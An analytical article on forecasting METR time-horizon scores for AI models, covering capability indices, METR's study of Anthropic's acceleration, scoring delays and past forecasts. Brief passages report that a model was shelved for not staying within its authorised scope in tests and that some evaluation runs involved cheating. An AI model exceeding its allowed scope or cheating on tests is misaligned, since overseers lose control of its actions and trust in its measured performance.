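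Another weakness is that researchers sometimes give an agent a task that is unclear or impossible, or that fails because of a broken tool. Naam raised OpenAI's 80% horizon to allow for this and says his main conclusions still hold, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. On METR's average curve in 2025, doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by about 1.8. At that rate, if one task in ten were impossible, the 50% horizon would fall by about 23% and the 80% horizon by about 55%. If one in five were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length.

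Impossible tasks do not explain slow growth as easily. If their share stayed the same, they would reduce every month's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam's stronger argument is therefore the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon after June, which would mean the gap is widening. The widening would be an illusion only if the share of impossible or unusually hard tasks had risen, which may have happened if researchers were handing over more difficult work.

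Google has published only one period of data, so the evidence for a widening gap comes from OpenAI alone.

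## Capability indices as a substitute for a missing score

When METR has not scored a model, forecasters can estimate its time horizon from other tests, most often using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI measures general capability across many benchmarks, including mathematics tests, so converting an ECI score into a time horizon adds its own error.

### How Epoch builds the index

Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *α*. The three are linked by an S-shaped curve:

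expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In Epoch's index, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty in human working time, while Epoch estimates difficulty and ability together from the scores alone. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if a third model has scores on some of the benchmarks used for each. The index can therefore cover years in which older benchmarks became too easy.

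Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* disputes this, arguing that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

Epoch can score many more models than METR, which has to run every model itself. Epoch needs only four benchmark results to score a model, and it runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Its index also has no maximum, so it can rank models beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's TH1.1 suite.

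The wide coverage has drawbacks. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and they choose which results to report, although Epoch reduces the second problem by running benchmarks itself. A specialised model can score low despite being very good in its field. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when its own results have not.

Combining different subjects in one number makes sense only if models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a subject and 0.68 for pairs across subjects. A model's results in mathematics are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how well it codes.

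### Five points per doubling

According to Epoch, a gain of five index points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. That gives a simple conversion:

horizon step = 2^(gain in index points / 5)

A gain of 2.4 points is 0.48 doublings, or a step of about 1.4x.

Naam applies the five-point rule to the 80% horizon and credits it to unnamed "others", who derived it from the models in METR's sample. Epoch's description does not give a success rate. The statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting, who has worked with both organisations, recalls in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that Epoch's launch comparison used the 50% horizon. The two horizons have doubled at similar rates, so the rule may work roughly for both.

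Mordi, in *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon*, reports that Epoch later used the index to predict METR's scores with an R² of 0.92, meaning that the index accounted for 92% of the variation in horizons among the models in the fit. Predictions for individual models can still miss by a sizable factor because horizons vary so widely. The horizons of the ten OpenAI and Anthropic flagships on TH1 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 have a standard deviation of 1.9 doublings. If the fit covered a similar range, the remaining 8% of the variation would leave a typical error of about 0.55 doublings, or a factor of 1.5.

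Such a forecast would miss by about 0.44 doublings on average. This is no better than the simple rules tested earlier, which ignore the new model's test results and missed by 0.40 to 0.46. Epoch's figure for Opus 4.5 was further off than usual, at 2.6 hours compared with METR's 4.8 hours on TH1.

### Index steps between flagships

Epoch's scores for OpenAI's flagships give four steps after GPT-5:

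| Flagship | Index score | Gain in points | Implied horizon step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 3.8 | 1.7x |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 2.4 | 1.4x |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 2.4 | 1.4x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 7.4 | 2.8x |

The median gain is 3.1 points, or 1.5x, and the average is 4.0 points, or 1.7x. The standard deviation is 2.4 points, or 0.47 doublings, somewhat less than the 0.63 doublings for METR's nine same-developer steps since GPT-4.

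The two largest gains each span more than one release because the table leaves out GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With those models included, OpenAI gained the same 16 points in six steps, an average of 2.7 points, or 1.4x, per step. The two gains between consecutive flagships in the table are both 2.4 points, but two cases from one company could easily match by chance.

The average index step is smaller than METR's 1.9x partly because OpenAI was releasing models more often. The index implies that the time horizon doubled every 122 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to the 131-day doubling time that METR fitted to its own scores since 2023.

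Index scores also have wide uncertainty intervals. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, or 0.35 doublings, compared with about half a doubling for METR's scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. With errors that large, a gain of 2.4 points between two models could be noise, unless their scores share much of the error.

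The choice of releases seems to matter less for longer trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted eight growth curves to several versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is close to a list of flagships. Epoch's main conclusions held for both.

### Anthropic's own index

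Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, and began publishing it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to a summary by hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, it extends Epoch's code and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

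In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index puts more weight on coding and on tasks where a model works through many steps by itself. He thinks Epoch's index depends more on mathematics for the strongest models. If he is right, Anthropic's index should be the better substitute for METR's tests.

The consultant's results are consistent with that. After reading the scores off Anthropic's chart, abstatisticalconsulting fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of METR's horizons, and got an R² above 0.99 at 50% success. The line predicted these horizons for two newer models:

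| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

These predictions imply a different conversion between index points and time horizon from Epoch's. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which describes the company's tests of the model, puts that model 1.0 point above the company's earlier trend and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. The two models are therefore about 4.5 points apart, after allowing for the nine days between them. The consultant's line gives Mythos Preview a horizon 2.1 times as long, or 1.1 doublings, so a doubling takes only about four points on Anthropic's index. A 2.4-point gain on that index would correspond to a horizon 1.5 times as long.

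METR later measured an early version of Mythos Preview at about 3.1 hours for 80% success, well below the predicted 5.5 hours. Starting from the predecessor's measured horizon would have given a closer estimate. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, forecastingaifutures read a gain of about seven points over Claude Opus 4.6 from the chart in the Opus 4.7 card. Applied to Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 71 minutes, that gain gives 3.1 hours at five points per doubling and 4.0 hours at four. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was probably already below the consultant's line, and this method carries that shortfall over to the next model. This is only one case, though, and reading scores off a chart adds an error of perhaps a point.

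### Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours

In the spring, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had also estimated Mythos Preview's horizon from Anthropic's index. He got about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. By November, according to Naam, Todd was using the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Naam does not say which success rate the November figure is for. At 50%, it would be no higher than Todd's spring estimate for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's index had risen since then. At 80%, it would be three to four times the roughly nine hours implied by the Epoch-based estimate that Naam uses elsewhere in the article. The 80% reading fits the rise in the index better, but then two conversions of similar indices differ by almost two doublings. Both figures are estimates, not measurements, and both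 exceed the 80% horizons to which forecasters could fit a line.

### When overall ability and coding differ

The conversion assumes that a model's general score reflects its ability on METR's software-heavy tasks, but that assumption can fail. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on Epoch's software-engineering index.

If the horizon doubles with every five points, the general scores imply that Astra's horizon is 1.3 times as long as Fable 5.1's, while the software scores imply that Fable 5.1's is 1.5 times as long as Astra's. Switching from one index to the other therefore changes the ratio between the two models' horizons by a factor of two. Epoch puts both indices on the same scale, but the software engineering index uses only a subset of the benchmarks, and Epoch can calculate a score from as few as two.

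Other coding tests don't clearly show which model is better. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra scored 67.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 67.2 on Artificial Analysis's coding-agent index. Artificial Analysis (2026) treated the scores as equal and found that Astra cost about 40% less per task. In OpenAI's own results, Astra led by 74.1% to 67.4% on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. The software index is closer to what METR tests, but Fable 5.1's three-point lead there is too small to justify a confident forecast that it would score higher on METR's tests.

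The number of index points that corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon may also change over time. Epoch found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. If five points corresponded to a doubling after those changes, about 3.7 points would have done so before. For the number to stay fixed, both growth rates would have had to speed up by the same percentage. The exact figure means little, because the changes came six months apart and both estimates are uncertain.

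A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* favors the index as a measure of general progress because it draws on more, and more varied, data. The commenter argues that raising METR's score requires more consistent success on longer coding tasks. A forecaster predicting METR's score needs to know how well a model does on such tasks, even if the index is a better guide to overall progress.

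### METR's study of Anthropic

The indices above mostly cover models that developers have announced. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR also examined models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores and data on training and computing, and let it interview about 15 employees. METR published its findings on 5 November.

From October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also used other evidence and judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

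Three unreleased models affected the estimate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7x in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. The newsletter thezvi argues that the public scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

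Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

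METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report's opening, gives two reasons it might be too low: some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

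### Explanations for the acceleration

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

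According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This does not directly contradict METR, whose firm claim covers only training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running AI models for its researchers. Money spent on running those models counts both as higher spending and as use of AI.

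The philosopher Toby Ord questions the size of the acceleration. As Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates the acceleration at about 1.4x. This is below METR's interval, which starts at 1.5x, but the interval doesn't refute his estimate. It mostly reflects uncertainty about the slope once a shape for the trend has been chosen, and Ord is proposing a different shape.

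Anthropic's earlier estimates varied widely depending on when the change in growth was assumed to begin. Its Mythos Preview system card estimated that growth became 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on the jump between two models. METR had more models after the change, and Rodriguez reports that nearly all of METR's alternative analyses, including some that left out particular models, still gave a figure of about two.

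Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. That may be true, but outside forecasters cannot weigh the redacted evidence.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with theirs, and METR accepts that catching up could explain this. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

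### What unreleased models imply for the next release

Before the change, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year. The table shows what different accelerations would imply for a flagship released 90 days after its predecessor, at five points per doubling:

| Growth compared with the earlier rate | Gain in 90 days | Implied horizon step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0x (no acceleration) | 3.8 points | 1.7x |
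| 1.4x (Ord) | 5.4 points | 2.1x |
| 1.5x (bottom of METR's interval) | 5.7 points | 2.2x |
| 1.9x (METR's estimate) | 7.3 points | 2.7x |
| 2.8x (top of METR's interval) | 10.7 points | 4.4x |

At four points per doubling, METR's central estimate would imply a 3.5x gain. These figures suggest a larger step from Anthropic than METR's past average of 1.9x, but they apply only if the company's public releases keep pace with its internal models.

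If Anthropic always released models three months after finishing them, the delay would not change the size of the public steps. A longer delay would make the next step smaller. Releasing Model 4 without releasing Models 2 and 3 would combine several internal gains into one public step. METR's report uses codenames, so these models are hard to match with public releases such as Claude Fable 5.2.

A developer can also keep its strongest model back and release a weaker one. Mythos Preview scored about seven points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, but Anthropic did not make it generally available. Nine days later, it released Opus 4.7, which scored only about 2.5 points above Opus 4.6. A forecaster who expected the next public flagship to match Mythos Preview would have predicted a 2.6x step, while Opus 4.7's index score implied 1.4x.

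## Which releases get scored, and how soon

METR may publish a new model's score months late or not at all, so a forecast can fail even when its estimate of the model's gain is good. By 2 September 2026, METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's April 2026 flagship. A question on whether Opus 4.7's horizon would pass some threshold by the end of August could only resolve "no" or be cancelled, regardless of the model's ability.

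### Delays since o3

METR keeps a dated log of the scores it adds to its time-horizon page. The table compares those dates with the models' release dates, starting with o3, which came out the month after METR introduced the measure.

| Flagship | Released | Score logged | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 20 Jul 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 |
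| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | none by 2 Sep 2026 | |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | none by 2 Sep 2026 | |
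| Grok 4.3 | spring 2026 | none by 2 Sep 2026 | |

GPT-5's score is dated a day before the model's release in the log, which is treated as no delay in the table. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are missing from the table because the log has no entry for either, although METR scored both. tdko wrote that METR had "finally" tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its score probably took a while.

The ten flagships with a logged score all got it within 90 days. That makes METR look more dependable than it is, because the three without a score drop out of the calculation. Counting them gives these shares:

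| Scored within | All 13 flagships | The 9 released since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 (46%) | 2 (22%) |
| 60 days | 9 (69%) | 5 (56%) |
| 90 days | 10 (77%) | 6 (67%) |

The right-hand column is the better guide to a current release, but even its shares are probably too high. METR describes its list of three as "some" of the recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 also had no entry in the log, and all five had been out for at least 30 days by 2 September. Adding them lowers the 30-day share from 22% to 14%.

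METR's update of 20 November scored at least one later model. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI had begun rolling out that model on 3 September, 78 days before the update. Faisal's account of the time horizons names no other model, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were scored too. If they were, their scores came about half a year or more after release and do not change the shares in the table.

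By then GPT-6 Astra was no longer OpenAI's newest flagship. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, three days before METR's update. Before that release, forecasters had no published TH2 score from which to estimate the new model's gain.

### Why some releases have no score

An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and try it on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. In theory the main runs then take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Several people then review the runs flagged for possible cheating. For models with downloadable weights, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep METR's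 private tasks.

A score on release day requires access before release. METR had early access to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it logged the score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released the model. No flagship since then has had a score less than 15 days after release. A forecaster who learns that METR already has access to an unreleased model should assign a much higher probability to a quick score.

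METR says limited capacity is the main reason for gaps. It tends to prioritise evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy risks, though it also tests some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. METR spent much of 2026 on risk assessments. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June centres on its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A subsequent study of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access.

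The log has no additions between 8 May and 2 September, a gap of 117 days. Staff shortages may explain part of it, but the gap also began on the day METR warned that TH1.1 was unreliable above 16 hours. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it considers reliable, and TH1.1 could have produced few such estimates for the best models. The Decoder reported that METR ran GPT-5.5 in its expenditure-horizon test in July, so lack of access doesn't explain that model's missing score from then on.

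TH2 has longer tasks, so the ceiling should matter less for the next few releases. It doesn't change the number of staff, but METR says it is working to make the process faster.

### Whether the missing scores distort the record

If METR is more likely to test a model that it expects to set a record, the published steps will overstate the typical step. The delays between release and score give some evidence of this preference. Six of the ten scored flagships had the highest score METR had published by that day, and their scores appeared a median of 13 days after release. The other four scores took 1, 36, 55 and 77 days.

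That is weak evidence. Three of the six date from before November 2025, when METR scored all the flagships in the log more quickly, including Opus 4.1, which was not one of the six and waited only a day. Of the three models that waited longer than a month without setting a record, two are from Google, and METR may have had later access to them. How quickly METR scores models is also a separate question from which models it scores. Showing that selection inflates the published steps would require scores for the models METR skipped.

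Capability indices can roughly substitute for two of them. GPT-5.5 gained 2.4 points over GPT-5.4 on Epoch's index, and Opus 4.7 gained about 2.5 over Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's. Each gain implies a step of about 1.4x, below the 1.9x average of the nine published steps since GPT-4. Including both would lower that average to 1.8x and the median from 1.6x to 1.5x. On this evidence, the distortion is small and well within the error of a single METR score.

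The bias can also run in the opposite direction. METR cannot reliably estimate the ability of a model that passes nearly every task in a suite, so the largest gains may be missing from the record. This was a real possibility from May 2026, when the leading models reached the limit of TH1.1. The data cannot show which effect was stronger.

### Models that never ship

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the model because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Fifty days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. IBTimes UK treats GPT-6 Astra as that model's predecessor. A forecasting question that named GPT-6.1 Astra lost its subject in September, while one about "OpenAI's next flagship" was still open.

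The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did go on sale, so a question that used only the name "GPT-6.1" could have led to an argument about whether the model had come out.

Nobody outside the companies can count how often they cancel a trained model, because most cancelled models never get a public name. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions a 2022 model that METR came across at Anthropic and that the company never released. Models that forecasters ask about by name are probably more likely to ship than trained models in general, since a name usually becomes public when a launch is near. GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to put the chance that a named model ships below 100%.

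### Multiplying the three chances

A "yes" on a question about a named model needs three things to happen:

chance of "yes" = chance of release × chance of a score by the deadline, if released × chance of passing the threshold, if scored

The first two depend on each other because a late release leaves METR less time to publish a score. An example is a 120-day question on whether METR will publish a 50% horizon at least twice the predecessor's. The release chances below are invented for illustration, but the chances of a score are the shares scored among flagships released since November 2025.

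| Release | Assumed chance | Days left for METR | Chance of a score in that time | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 30% | 90 | 67% | 20% |
| Day 60 | 30% | 60 | 56% | 17% |
| Day 90 | 30% | 30 | 22% | 7% |
| Not in time | 10% | | | 0% |

The last column adds up to about 43%, which is a 90% chance of release times a 48% chance of a score. Four of the nine steps since GPT-4 were above 2x, which gives a 44% chance that the model more than doubles its predecessor's horizon. The chance that it is released, gets a score and passes 2x is therefore 0.90 × 0.48 × 0.44, or 19%. A forecast based only on the size of past steps would have been 44%. Even a forecaster who felt sure of the doubling should go no higher than 43%.

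The third figure must describe the models that METR scores, which may differ from all releases for the reasons above. A question about doubling also needs a score for the predecessor on the same suite. If the question is void whenever METR publishes no score, the first two chances no longer apply and the answer is 44% again.

### Wording that decides the answer

Several details can turn the same model and the same evaluation into a "yes" or a "no":

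| Detail | A case where it matters |
|---|---|
| Model variant | METR logged a score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but none for GPT-5.1 |
| Task suite | GPT-5 scored 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 on TH1.1 |
| Success rate | Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours at 50% and 71 minutes at 80% |
| Estimate or lower bound | METR gave "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270, depending on how METR counts them |
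| Later revisions | METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and corrected it to 12 |

The question also has to name the evaluator and the measure, because "time horizon" has more than one meaning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without first writing out its reasoning. METR's figure, from a different set of tasks, is about a working week, which at 40 hours is 60 to 160 times as long.

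A lower bound such as "at least 16 hours" is enough to resolve a question with a threshold of 12 hours, but not one with a threshold of 20. Whoever resolves the second question has to choose between "no", a cancellation and a guess. Question writers can avoid the guess by counting only METR's central estimate and specifying what happens if METR gives none.

Revisions can reverse the answer to a forecasting question within days. Opus 4.6 passed a 14-hour threshold on 20 February 2026 but fell below it on 3 March, when METR corrected its software. Question writers should specify whether the first published figure counts or the one on METR's page at the deadline. They should also specify whether a figure in a separate post counts, since METR published its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol without adding the model to the log.

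## What forecasters predicted, and how it turned out

Few people have publicly predicted a named model's METR score. Prediction markets mostly ask how high the best score from any developer will be by a certain date, a question that can be resolved even if a particular model is never released. Most forecasts for named models are in comments and blog posts, and few include a probability.

The errors below are in doublings. A positive error means that the score was higher than the forecast.

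### GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that GPT-5's 50% horizon would be 15 minutes short of twice o3's, according to a comment in tdko's thread. With o3 at 92 minutes, that gives 169 minutes, or 1.8 times o3's horizon. GPT-5 scored 137 minutes at launch on the old task suite, so the forecast was 0.3 doublings too high. On the newer suite, TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 times o3's, which matches the ratio he predicted.

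In August 2025, a commenter in the same thread hoped that Gemini 3 would be much better at coding. Another, Aaron Staley, replied that quadrupling Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon was only a remote possibility. He argued that skill in mathematics is a poor guide to coding as an agent, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten o3 at olympiad problems but trailed it on METR's tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro came out in November and scored 5.7 times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 3.7 times as high after a rough adjustment for the change in test suite. Staley was too pessimistic, though with that adjustment it is unclear whether the horizon quadrupled.

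Manifold, a play-money prediction site, had a question about the same model: *Will GPT-5.1 have a longer METR time horizon than Gemini 3?* The question's creator counted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, as GPT-5.1, and any model in the Gemini 3 series as Gemini 3. Traders put the chance of a "yes" at 48%, so they thought it about as likely as not that a Gemini 3 model would reach more than 4.2 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro was already out by then, and traders could see its results on other tests.

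The price of the same question later fell to 21%, possibly after METR published Gemini 3 Pro's score. The corrected score is about 3.7 hours, which implies that the answer is "no".

A commenter, StanislavKrym, calculated what time horizon Claude Opus 4.5 would have if the ratio between Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models stayed the same. The ratio came from a single pair of models, Opus 4 at 80 minutes and Sonnet 4 at 68. Applied to Sonnet 4.5's 113 minutes, it gave about 133 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's first figure for the model was 4 hours 50 minutes, as quoted in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). The estimate was 1.1 doublings too low, the largest error among the named-model forecasts here.

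Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025) asks when a Google model of about Gemini 2.5 Pro's scale, rather than a particular release, will reach eight hours at 80% success. The one person who had answered gave a median of July 2029, so it will take years to learn how accurate that forecast was.

### Estimating Opus 4.6 from other benchmarks

The most detailed forecast of a named model's score dates from February 2026, when a forecaster set out to estimate the horizons of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them. The forecaster first asked their Twitter followers, whose answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

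The forecaster then built an estimate in three steps:

1. Take the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and add four newer benchmarks, because the latest models had few results on the older ones. This left ten benchmarks of agentic work or hard reasoning.
2. Refit the model to get a single ability score for each AI system.
3. Fit a straight line between ability and the logarithm of METR's horizon, using eight models that METR had scored since o3. The most capable models counted up to twice as much as the least capable.

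The line matched the known scores of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well. But Opus 4.6 had results on only four of the benchmarks and GPT-5.3-Codex on only three. They shared one benchmark, on which GPT-5.3-Codex led by 65% to 63%. The method still put Opus 4.6 far ahead, almost entirely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

The forecaster didn't trust that result because developers choose which benchmark scores to announce, and Anthropic's models had tended to fall slightly short of the line. The final guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

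The forecaster's prediction was 0.5 doublings below METR's corrected score of 12 hours, and the Twitter followers' was 0.6 below. Both were closer than extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from Opus 4.5, which gives less than seven hours.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February with many benchmark results, and the forecaster added them the next day. With the new results, ARC-AGI-2 looked easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, looked harder. The updated forecast put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of both at 11 hours.

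Adding one new model had therefore reversed the predicted order of two others, without any new information about either. METR scored Opus 4.6 above the other two, so the extra data had made the predicted ranking less accurate. The forecaster had expected Gemini 3.1 Pro to score below the 11 hours predicted for it, because Gemini 3 Pro had scored 18.5% below its own fitted value.

### Forecasts of the pace in 2025

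Some forecasting questions are about the best score any model will reach by a given date. The answer depends on how many companies release models before then, as well as on how much each model gains.

An early example on Manifold was *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* ("SotA" is short for state of the art). The starting point was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025, and traders put the chance of a doubling in time at 69%. One trader argued that horizons had recently been doubling about every three months, far faster than the seven-month trend. GPT-5 more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in August, over a month before the deadline.

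Traders on Manifold also bet on whether progress would slow. *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* would resolve yes if the doubling time stayed above six months for at least four months before 2026. The market's probability was 84% at one point and 18% later, after the creator had clarified the rules.

One trader read the rules to mean that the answer would be "no" if a model scoring at least 220 minutes came out by 7 December. Opus 4.5 met that condition 13 days early. But from o3 in April to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the best score was doubling only about once every eight or nine months. The scores could support either answer, so the fall from 84% to 18% may have had more to do with the rules than with AI progress.

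Some forecasts from this period were much too high. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) looked back on a scenario in which companies scaled up reinforcement learning so successfully that the 50% horizon reached eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than the scores showed. A commenter in tdko's thread, β-redex, noted that one line on its chart reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. β-redex could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. With less than five months left, that would have required three doublings, one about every 49 days.

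β-redex was right. The best 50% score on TH1 rose by 2.1x between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and even Opus 4.6, released the following February, reached only 71 minutes at 80%. But β-redex also expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year, and Opus 4.5 had twice its horizon by November. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* authors, agreed in reply that progress was slower than in the scenario. He added that the line was a simplified version of the group's model, which GPT-5's score did not strongly contradict.

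### The best score by February and by August 2026

Manifold's market *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covered models released by the end of February, and METR had two more months to score them. The first column of odds below probably dates from January, when Opus 4.5 held the record at under five hours. The second column shows the odds after METR first scored Opus 4.6.

| Best 50% horizon | Before Opus 4.6's score | After |
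|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 to 6 hours | 25% | under 1% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 57% | under 1% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 13% | 92% |
| 16 hours or more | 4% | 7% |

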